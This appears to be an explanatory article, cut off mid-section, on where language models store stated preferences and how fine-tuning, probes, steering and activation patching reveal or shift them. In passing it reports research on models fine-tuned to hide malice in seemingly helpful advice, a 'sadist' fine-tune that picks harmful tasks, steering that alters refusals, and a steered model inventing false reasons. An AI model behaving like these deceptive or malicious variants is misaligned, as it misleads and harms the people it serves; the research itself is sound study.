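# Where a language model stores a stated preference, and how small weight changes shift its answers

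## What is a stated preference, and what would it mean for a model to store one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer people's questions. When asked for its favourite animal, an assistant will usually name one. A developer can change which animal it names with a fairly small amount of extra training, which can also change its answers to questions unrelated to animals. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have tried to find out where a network stores such a preference and how much of the training an outsider could reconstruct from the finished model.

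The word "preference" here describes behaviour. It leaves open whether the model likes anything.

### From text to the next token

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is a fairly typical mid-sized one, with vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers.

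Each layer has two blocks. The attention block scores earlier positions in the text for relevance to the current one, then mixes information from them in proportion to the scores. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each block adds its output to the vector it reads rather than overwriting it, so the vector at each position accumulates the outputs of all the layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the whole architecture in these terms.

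The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay fixed across conversations. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, including the residual stream. A preference that persists across conversations has to depend on the weights, but it can affect an answer only through the activations. This is much of the reason it is hard to say where a preference is stored.

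To produce a token, the model takes the final vector at the last position, which is the only position with access to the whole input, and multiplies it by one more matrix with a column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token, its logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the final vector as a plain sum:

final vector = starting vector + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

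The logit for "owl" is this vector multiplied by the owl column, so it is also a sum of contributions from every block in every layer. (Most models rescale the vector just before this step, which makes the contributions harder to calculate.) The architecture has no part set aside for opinions about animals.

The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

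The model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### A favourite animal as a distribution

A stated preference is what a model says it likes or would choose when asked. Suppose someone asks a model for its favourite animal, in one word, in a thousand separate conversations, and it answers "octopus" 350 times, "dolphin" 250 times, "dog" 150 times, "owl" 50 times, and various other animals the remaining 200 times. Because the answers vary, we should measure the whole distribution.

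Suppose fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, raises the logit of "owl" by two and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows each logit relative to that of "octopus", which is set to zero.

| Answer | Logit before | Share before | Logit after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| octopus | 0.00 | 35% | 0.00 | 26.5% |
| dolphin | −0.34 | 25% | −0.34 | 18.9% |
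| dog | −0.85 | 15% | −0.85 | 11.4% |
| owl | −1.95 | 5% | 0.05 | 28.0% |
| all others | – | 20% | – | 15.2% |

Adding 2 to an answer's logit multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4. The odds of "owl" therefore rise from 5 to 95 to roughly 37 to 95, which takes its probability from 5% to 28%. Every other animal becomes less likely even though its logit hasn't changed. The same shift would take an answer from 50% to 88%, but one that started at 0.1% would only reach 0.7%, and a tester could easily miss that change.

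The sampling method also affects the results. Many tests run at "temperature zero", a setting at which the model always gives its top answer. This model would then have answered "octopus" every time before training and "owl" every time after, as if one preference had replaced another outright. At the ordinary setting, eight questions would be too few to tell the two versions apart with confidence, because the model has a one-in-three chance of naming an owl at least once before training and a 7% chance of never naming one after. A researcher who has the weights can skip the sampling and read the logits directly.

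Real distributions are often more lopsided than this one. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 language models up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees. When told to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh asked for examples rather than favourites, but the gemstone results are directly relevant to measuring favourites. The models answered "Name a gemstone" with diamond 30% of the time and sapphire 27%. When a smaller panel of 44 models was asked for "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were diamond.

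So the distribution depends on the model, the question and the persona, which is the character the model plays in a conversation. By default, that character is a helpful assistant. The same model playing a pirate may choose parrots more often.

### How fine-tuning moves the logits

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example answers. It does this by reducing a number called the loss, which for SFT is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token of the example, summed over the tokens. If the example answer is "owl", the loss is 3.0 when the model gives it a probability of 5%, and 1.3 when the probability is 28%. At each step, the training algorithm computes which direction of change in each adjustable weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in those directions. A step on one prompt also shifts the model's answers to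 other prompts. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) breaks this effect down mathematically.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Its loss is

−log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that the developer sets. Let "owl" be the chosen answer and "octopus" the rejected one. The square bracket starts at zero, which makes the loss 0.69. Once owl has gained two logits on octopus the bracket equals two, and with β at 0.1 the loss has fallen to 0.60. Since only the gap between the two answers counts, the loss can fall while both become less likely. Ren and Sutherland observed exactly this when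 the answer pairs came from a fixed collection and not from the model's own output.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from example answers. Human raters, a second model that imitates their ratings, or an automatic check gives each answer a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. An answer that the model never produces cannot earn a reward, so the method can only reinforce answers the model already has some chance of producing.

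Developers often apply all three in turn, and a few publish the model after each stage. Parikh used such a series for OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, to see when its one-word answers came to resemble those of other models. The share that matched the most common answer among the 105 models was 23% before any fine-tuning, 54% after SFT, 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. Some of the first jump came from the model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh instead compared the logits of about six candidate answers per category, the untuned model already ranked the common answer first in 68% of categories. SFT left that figure unchanged but put more probability on the top-ranked answer. However, the untuned model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, while the SFT version did in 27 of 198. A preference that appears after fine-tuning may therefore be an existing leaning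 made stronger or something close to new, and it is impossible to tell which from the final answers alone.

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model or only a few. The method in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. Where the original model multiplies by a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned one multiplies by

W + BA

in which A and B are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A reduces the incoming vector to eight numbers and B expands these back to 4,096, so the addition can respond to only eight directions in its input and write along only eight in its output, however long the training lasts. As *BaLoRA* (2026) sets out, B usually starts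 at zero, which means that the model begins training with its behaviour unchanged, and at the end the developer can add BA into W for good. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

The weight update is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning. With LoRA, this difference is BA, so anyone looking for an acquired preference has far fewer numbers to search. A small update can still have a large effect. In principle, a rank-one update would be enough to make the model answer "owl", because it would only have to write one vector, pointing along the owl column, whenever the question is about favourite animals.

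### What a model answers and what it picks

Economists have long distinguished what people say they prefer from what they choose. A language model's revealed preference is what it picks when made to choose between options. The fine-tuned model might name the owl when asked for its favourite animal, but still choose to write a poem about an octopus rather than one about an owl.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) measured how much models' stated preferences differ from their choices in concrete scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, each involving two competing principles, and used ten paraphrases of each question to estimate how often a model favoured each principle. They then posed scenarios in which one option matched one principle, and took the absolute difference between how often the model favoured a principle in the general questions and in the scenarios. The difference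 averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, and they left it out of the comparison.

In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians. When there were two people in the car's new path, it chose not to swerve. This change in behaviour hardly contradicts its general answer, which was about sacrificing one life. Another general question asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the scenarios then cast the model as Peter or Kate. A model could hold a steady view about people in general and still answer differently for Kate. Noise also inflates the averages, because ten paraphrases give only a rough estimate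 and an absolute difference is never negative. The gap is probably real, but 0.37 is too high an estimate of how often these models contradict their stated preferences.

The gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices depends heavily on how one asks. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first through abstract comparisons and then through choices in moral dilemmas. When every question forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B had a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Letting the model answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and dropping those answers, raised the correlation to about 0.7. Forced choices had evidently mixed firm preferences with nearly random choices. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many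 models fell to around zero or below, because too few definite choices remained to rank the values.

Medical decisions allow a stricter comparison. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models to diagnose patients or defer, and separately to report how bad they considered a missed illness or a deferral relative to a false alarm. Combined with the models' own probability estimates, these reported values predicted between 24% and 60% of the decisions. Values that the researchers inferred from the decisions predicted 61% to 82%. The inferred values had an advantage because they were fitted to the same decisions they predicted, but so few numbers were fitted that this can hardly account for the whole difference. When Llama 4 Scout reported its values for a specific case, they predicted 60% of its decisions, compared with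 61% for the inferred values. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the figures were 28% and 82%.

Two other papers report similar results. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to others and to the environment in dedicated preference questions than in strategic games, where they gave more weight to their own payoff. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between measured preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models, though not the latest frontier ones.

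A model's stated preference can change even when the meaning of the question stays the same. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion-survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, the models rated pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models to explain the rating before giving it shifted the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

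In earlier work, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they gave the model a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose neutral in every comparison. The neutral answer isn't necessarily the true one. Training may have taught the model to choose neutral on such subjects whenever the format allows, and the forced ranking may still predict something about its behaviour elsewhere. The answers from either format alone therefore can't be treated as the model's preference.

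Newer models have the same weakness, though some of their leanings survive rewording. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or fictional cities, using 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two do you prefer?" and both orders of each pair. All five favoured larger numbers, which won 70% to 79% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 also picked whichever name came first 82% of the time. Answers also varied between paraphrases by more than chance would explain. The clearest outlier, "which one would you put first?", shifted answers towards alphabetical order.

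For the owl, one question before training and one after would be weak evidence. A better test would ask dozens of questions, some open-ended and some offering a choice between two animals, with each pair in both orders. It would put the same questions to the model before and after fine-tuning. If the model picks the owl more often after fine-tuning on nearly all of them, it has a preference, and it is worth looking for where that preference is stored.

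### Three meanings of "stored"

If the owl passes this test, the claim that the model stores a preference for owls could mean any of three things.

The claim that a model stores a preference may mean that the preference is readable, so an observer with access to the activations can predict the choice before the model makes it. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that they fit on known cases and try out on new ones. A second claim is that certain activations cause the choice. Researchers test this by intervening while the model runs. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace activations in one run with those from another run or another model. A third claim is that a particular weight update installed the preference. Researchers test this by removing all or part of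 the update, or by adding it to the original model. Localisation is the search for the layers, components or weights responsible for a behaviour, and the word can refer to the second claim or the third.

A probe may read a preference from activity that plays no part in the model's choice. Imagine that two numbers in the residual stream, the 10th and the 900th, both rise when the model is about to favour an owl, but that later blocks and the final matrix ignore the 900th. A probe on the 900th would predict the answers perfectly, but changing that number would not affect them. Even when a preference can be both read and steered, the two may work best at different layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that both predicts and controls the model's choices between tasks. Reading it worked best at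 layer 32, and steering with it worked best at layer 23.

Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can show that a direction changes the answer without showing that the model uses that direction when left alone. Adding a large enough multiple of the owl column to the final vector makes "owl" the top answer in any model, including one that has never favoured owls. Patching comes closer to the model's ordinary workings, because the transplanted activations come from a real run. But if a researcher transplants the entire residual stream at the last position just before the output, the transplant already contains the answer, so its success reveals little about how the model arrived there.

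The activations that carry a preference also don't show which weights changed. If fine-tuning changed only the weights in layer 5, patching activations at layer 20 could still transfer the owl preference in full, even though layer 20's weights are identical in the two models. This is because every later layer reads what layer 5 has added to the residual stream. The patch shows that the information passes through layer 20, but finding where training introduced it requires comparing or editing the weights.

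Experiments on the weights also leave questions open. If deleting BA lowers the owl's share from 28% back to 5%, then the update caused that difference, given the rest of the model. But we still don't know whether anything in BA is specific to owls. The original weights already held the model's information about owls and produced the first 5%, and the update might work indirectly, for example by shifting the model towards a bookish persona that likes owls. The deletion also doesn't show which activations carry the effect, or whether a probe could find them. Deleting the update piece by piece can mislead too. If the changes in two layers are each enough to produce the preference, removing either one alone has no effect, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

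## Can a preference be read from a model's activations?

A linear probe predicts numbers, so researchers have to express a preference as numbers before they can read it from the activations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found a way to turn a model's choices between pairs of options into a score for each option, and Gilg and colleagues built their probe on this method. Both papers study the model's own preferences, whereas Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for parts of the attention blocks that encode the user's preferences.

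### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them, showing each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Models don't always repeat their choices, so the method treats the utility of an outcome x as a random quantity that follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

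P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

Suppose that writing a poem about an owl has a mean utility of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and that writing one about an octopus has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model picks the owl poem with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. If fine-tuning raised the owl poem's mean to 2.0, that probability would rise to Φ(1.5), or 93%.

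A computer searches for the means and standard deviations that make the observed choices most probable. As with logits, only the differences between utilities matter, so a positive utility means only that an option ranks above some others, not that the model likes it.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The procedure starts with a random selection of pairs, fits the utilities, and then asks about pairs with close estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

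A single set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle, such as preferring an owl to an octopus, an octopus to a dog and a dog to an owl. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted linear probes that predicted utilities from the activations. In larger models, the probes' utilities predicted choices nearly as accurately as utilities fitted directly to the choices. These results all come from forced choices, however, and Khan and colleagues showed that results can change a lot when a model may answer "neutral".

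### Fitting the probe

Gilg and colleagues used tasks instead of outcomes. They gave each model two tasks at a time, and it completed the one it picked, so the utilities describe revealed preferences. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included ordinary requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and requests for harmful help. They tested Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

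They then gave the model each task on its own, with no alternative to compare it with, and recorded the residual stream near the end of the user's message. In Gemma they used the marker that closes the message. At that point the model has processed the whole task but hasn't started its answer. The probe is

predicted utility = w · x + b

where x is the residual-stream vector, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant. In Gemma the vector has 5,376 numbers, and the researchers had 4,000 tasks to fit the probe on. With more weights than tasks, an ordinary fit could reproduce every training utility exactly and still fail on new tasks. They therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, chose the strength of the penalty on another 1,000 tasks, and tested the probe on the last 1,000. The list w is also a direction in the space of activations, and they call it the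 preference vector.

On the test tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, accounting for about 75% and 89% of the variation. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the fitting and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. In an earlier report on the same project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe with a correlation of 0.86 correctly predicted which of two tasks Gemma would choose 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the upper limit is about 87% because the fitted utilities themselves don't reproduce every choice.

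However, a probe can predict preferences from a task's content without detecting a preference. Gemma likes mathematics and avoids harmful requests. Its activations represent whether a task is a maths problem, and a probe could predict many preferences from that alone. To measure how well content predicts preferences, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector summarising its content. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted preferences better than this baseline did, by a wider margin on topics left out of the fitting.

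How impressive that result is depends on the encoder. The earlier report used one with only 22 million weights, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on unseen topics, against 0.82 for Gemma. A reader objected that this made the comparison too easy. The replacement, with about 8 billion weights, came close to the correlation of 0.63 that the report gives for a probe on Gemma's activations before any fine-tuning. So a good description of the task explains much of the signal, but not all of it. The rest could be an evaluation that fine-tuning added. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the model to gather more information about the task at the end of the user's message, which the report's author accepted as a possibility in the discussion.

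### Changing the preference and keeping the task

A better test holds the task fixed and changes the model's preference for it. Gilg and colleagues put a sentence such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before the tasks. For each task, they compared the change in how often the model picked it with the change in the probe's score. The two changes correlated at about 0.95 for tasks about the sentence's subject. In the earlier report, the correlation was 0.65 across all tasks, including those unrelated to the sentence.

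When a prompt praises cheese and the task is about cheese, the match can be detected without any preference. The researchers therefore also used tasks that set two stated preferences against each other, such as a maths problem about cheese after the prompt "You love cheese; you find math tedious". The text doesn't determine which preference outweighs the other, but the probe still tracked the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88.

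In the subtlest version, the prompt was a ten-sentence biography in which one sentence varied. For example, the character either was fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. The researchers scored 50 tasks under both biographies and checked which task's score changed most. It was the task that matched the edited sentence in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both misses on Qwen involved the same maths problem.

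These results rule out the possibility that the probe only recognises kinds of task. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that it responds to whether something has been praised in the conversation. One relevant test used a prompt to give Gemma an evil persona. The researchers supplied finished answers to harmful and harmless requests and read the probe at the end of each answer. Under Gemma's default persona, the harmful answers scored 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. With the text encoder, given the same conversations, the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01, but the harmful answers still scored lower.

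This suggests that the probe picks up how the current persona evaluates the answer, but the evidence is mixed. The reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the answer. The gap narrowed without reversing at the end of the user's message and in Qwen. The encoder's scores also reversed in another test, where the prompt told the model to lie and the probe had to separate true statements from false ones.

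### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the preference vector can cause choices as well as predict them. They showed Gemma two task descriptions, added the vector to the residual stream at every token of one, and subtracted it at every token of the other. At layer 23, changing the vector's strength from −6% to +6% of the average length of the residual-stream vectors raised the probability that Gemma chose the task with the added vector from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction at the same strength had no effect.

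The test used 150 pairs of tasks. The researchers picked the layer in a separate trial with 50 pairs, a few of which overlapped with the test pairs, and chose the 6% limit after seeing the results. These choices may make the exact endpoints slightly too favorable to the method, but a swing of this size doesn't depend on them.

Steering only one task produced about half the swing. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could stop Gemma from ever choosing it, while adding the vector made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it, probably because Gemma already rated most harmless tasks highly. Although the vector was fitted to revealed preferences, it also changed stated ones. When asked to rate its willingness to do something from 1 to 10, Gemma answered 0 at one extreme of steering and 12 at the other. The vector also affected whether Gemma refused requests.

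The earlier report found a much weaker effect. It steered with the layer-31 probe, which gave the best predictions, and shifted choices by only about 17%. It also used different pairs, but the layer seems to be the main reason for the difference. In the later experiments, steering worked from layer 17 to layer 26, peaked at layer 23, and collapsed above layer 35, while the probe generalised best at layer 32.

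This is probably because the two methods act on different positions in the text. Steering changes the tokens that describe the tasks, whereas the probe reads the marker after them. If attention has finished copying the evaluations to the marker by the late-twenties layers, changing the task tokens after that has little effect. The marker keeps accumulating information and becomes easier to read.

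Activation patching supports this account. Gilg and colleagues ran the model on the same two tasks in reverse order, copied the residual stream at the marker, and pasted it into the original run. Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices between layers 28 and 34, and had almost no effect again at layer 35. Later positions had evidently received the information by then. A probe can still read the preference from the marker well beyond layer 35, even though changing it there no longer affects the choice.

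By this stage, the marker partly holds a decision about position. In a smaller set of runs, the patch reversed 84% of choices when the tasks were the same, and 31% when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. With the unrelated tasks, the model was following something like "take the second one", regardless of how much it liked either task. Gilg and colleagues attribute the rest of the effect to information about the tasks, and call the whole account tentative.

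Experiments differ on whether reading or steering works at earlier layers. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B choose a number from 1 to 3 to score points, with a described pain or pleasure attached to one of the numbers. Their probes distinguished pain from pleasure perfectly from the first two layers on, but steering worked best on the attention output at layer 14. They examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so steering may work better at a later layer. The probes' perfect accuracy means little, since the prompts contained the words "pain" and "pleasure", which are readable as soon as they enter the model, and the researchers tested the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to. The model needs more layers to compute how much it favours a task, and in Gemma-3-27B that signal is clearest about halfway through.

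### How far the preference vector can be trusted

An accurate probe doesn't guarantee control over a model's choices. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe at layer 38 predicted utilities with a correlation of 0.946, better than any probe on Gemma, but steering at that layer moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Making the vector up to forty times stronger didn't help much. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, and this may weaken the effect of a change at one layer. The trial covered only ten pairs of tasks and six layers, so steering might work better elsewhere in the model.

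Directions other than the preference vector also predict preferences. Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from Gemma's recorded activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the process. On familiar topics, each new probe did almost as well as the one before. On unfamiliar topics, performance collapsed after the first removal, which suggests that most of the later probes relied on features specific to particular topics. But the second direction predicted the utilities of various prompted personas nearly as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. The preference vector also depends on the tasks used to fit it. Leaving out one of the five task sources and refitting turned the vector by as much as 45 degrees.

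In a further experiment, the researchers removed the direction while the model was running. Gemma still made the same choice on 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed it at layer 23. Strangely, removing a random direction changed more choices. The computation may be spread over many directions, so that the others make up for the missing one, or deleting one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. Either way, adding the vector is enough to change a choice, but the model can choose without it.

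### A direction from stated judgments

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found something similar in stated views. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They selected 134 of 175 statements to roughly balance support and opposition, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. At layer 28 of 48, that direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated with the model's answer at 0.892. The analysis did not use the answers directly, but balancing the statements made it likely that the main direction would reflect support and opposition.

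Steering along this direction changed the model's ratings of the statements and whether it called news headlines positive or negative, a task not used to find the direction. The researchers got similar results in eight models. They also derived a direction from simple claims about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b", and the positions of true and false claims along the two directions correlated at 0.995. They concluded that one axis represents both what the model considers good and what it accepts as true, and named it the Valence-Assent Axis. When they pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it often invented reasons for it. For example, it stated that i comes before h to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary.

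The preference vector shares this property. Gilg and colleagues fitted it to choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. Perhaps both teams found a general signal of approval rather than one specific to preferences, which would explain why a probe fitted to maths problems and essay requests works on so much else.

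Steering by Lu and colleagues shifted the model's choice between "correct" and "incorrect" but had no detectable effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana". They added the vector throughout the prompt, which can't favour one neutral option over another. Gilg and colleagues could make Gemma prefer either task because they applied the vector to that task's tokens. A general direction from bad to good can therefore produce a preference for owls only if something in the model moves owls towards the good end. After fine-tuning, that would have to be the weight update.

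### Prompted personas and trained ones

Prompted personas are a useful comparison because a prompt can change preferences without changing the weights. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities under six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. They applied the probe fitted on the default assistant to each persona's activations. If the probe predicted only the assistant's preferences, its predictions should correlate with a persona's utilities no better than the assistant's utilities do. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's utilities and +0.243 with the probe's predictions. The probe beat this baseline for all six personas, as did probes fitted on any of the other personas. Steering with the assistant's vector also worked on every persona, moving the average probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.05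 to 0.95.

The personas thus represent preferences in partly the same way, but the overlap is far from complete. The correlation of 0.243 is low, and each probe's predictions leaned towards the persona it was fitted on. Fitting a probe on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised its average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

The results differ for preferences that come from training. Gilg and colleagues took eleven publicly available versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned with LoRA to have a character such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. One was trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice. A probe fitted on the original Llama predicted the preferences of all eleven better than the original's utilities did. The gain was largest for the malicious version, whose utilities correlated with the original's at −0.14. The researchers chose the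 best layer for each character for some of these figures, which gives the probe a small advantage.

They also fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist with 1,485 examples, half showing sadistic behaviour and the rest giving bad medical and financial advice. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs that offered one. Its preferences were still readable, since a probe fitted on its own activations scored 0.71 at predicting its utilities. But the original Qwen's probe scored only −0.10 on the sadist, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 on the original. Probes transferred between prompted personas on Gemma typically scored between 0.4 and 0.7.

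The comparison doesn't establish that training wrote the sadist's preferences somewhere new, because it changes several things at once, including the model, the character and the type of training. In the earlier report, a probe fitted on Gemma's assistant scored −0.16 on a sadist created only by a prompt, so some of the failure may be due to the character. Gilg and colleagues also don't report how the utilities of the original Qwen and the sadist correlate. The correlation may well be negative, because the sadist ranked harmful requests near the top and mathematics at the bottom. If it were −0.5, a probe scoring −0.10 would have picked up a good deal of the structure they share. Isolating the effect of training would require creating the same sadist in Qwen with a prompt alone and applying the same probe.

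The type of training seems to matter. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied beliefs rather than preferences. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of historical figures such as Darwin, and used probes to measure how far false statements that the figure would have believed moved towards true ones in the model's activations. The average false statement scores 0 on their scale, and the average true one scores 1. SFT on 300 answers in character raised the scores by only 0.05, while character training, which combines DPO and SFT, raised them by 0.124. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly malicious raised the scores of a different set of falsehoods, about historical atrocities, by 0.28.

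Behaviour didn't follow the same order. When challenged, the character-trained models defended the false beliefs 62% of the time and the malicious model 56%, compared with 14% after SFT. Two models can therefore defend false beliefs about equally often even though their activations have changed by quite different amounts. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model, because training can turn the direction that carries the information. In the malicious model, the new truth direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the old one, an angle of about 55 degrees. If the sadist's training turned its preference direction even further, the old probe would fail, although the new preferences might have much the same form.

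Training can also change what depends on a direction without changing the direction itself. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models describe visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They derived a direction from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states of mind, and added it to the model's activations while the model reprocessed its finished descriptions of one zone. They then turned off the steering and asked which zone the model would continue in. Because the text was identical in every condition, any difference had to come from the attention activations stored for the earlier tokens. Five of seven models tended to favour the steered zone after positive steering and the other zone after negative steering.

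OLMo-2-32B, one of the five models, has published weights from each stage of training. In a related test, Berg and Kaiser found that the link between this direction and the model's choice was nearly absent before fine-tuning, small after SFT, and close to its final strength after DPO. The direction itself hardly changed between stages, so DPO apparently taught the model to choose according to a signal it already had. This may not be how every model learns to choose, since the effect wasn't robust in Gemma-3-27B, even though that model responds strongly to the preference vector.

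A weight update that makes a model prefer owls could therefore move its representation of owls along an existing direction of approval, make its answers depend more on that direction, or create a new one. In the first case, a probe fitted before the fine-tuning should give owls a higher score afterwards. If the score stays the same, the preference may still be there, and the next step would be to fit a new probe on the fine-tuned model's choices.

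## Which layers and weights hold what fine-tuning added?

Subtracting a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward gives the exact weight update. But for a model with eight billion weights, the update can be eight billion small differences, most of which may have little to do with owls. Researchers narrow the search mainly by patching activations from the tuned model into the original, grafting some of the tuned weights onto the original, measuring how much each layer changed, or splitting the update into separate directions. These methods often point to different layers.

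### Four ways to locate a change

Activation patching between models starts by running both models on the same text. The researcher then replaces the original model's residual stream after some layer ℓ with the tuned model's, and lets the original's remaining layers finish the computation:

h_ℓ(original) ← h_ℓ(tuned)

The effect is the resulting change in the margin between two answers:

margin = log p(owl) − log p(octopus)

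In the earlier example, fine-tuning moved this margin from −1.95 to 0.05. If a patch at layer 12 moved it from −1.95 to −0.45, the patch would recover 1.5 of the 2 logits, or 75% of the change.

Weight grafting copies weights instead of activations:

θ(grafted) = θ(original) + γ ∘ (θ(tuned) − θ(original))

Here θ stands for all the weights, γ is a list with a 0 or 1 for each weight, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The grafted model has the tuned weight wherever γ is 1. Patching at layer 12 carries over everything the tuned model's first 12 layers computed, while grafting layer 12's weights tests only what that layer does differently when it receives the original model's activations.

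Measuring the size of the update doesn't require running the model at all:

size of layer ℓ = √( Σ ‖W(tuned) − W(original)‖² )

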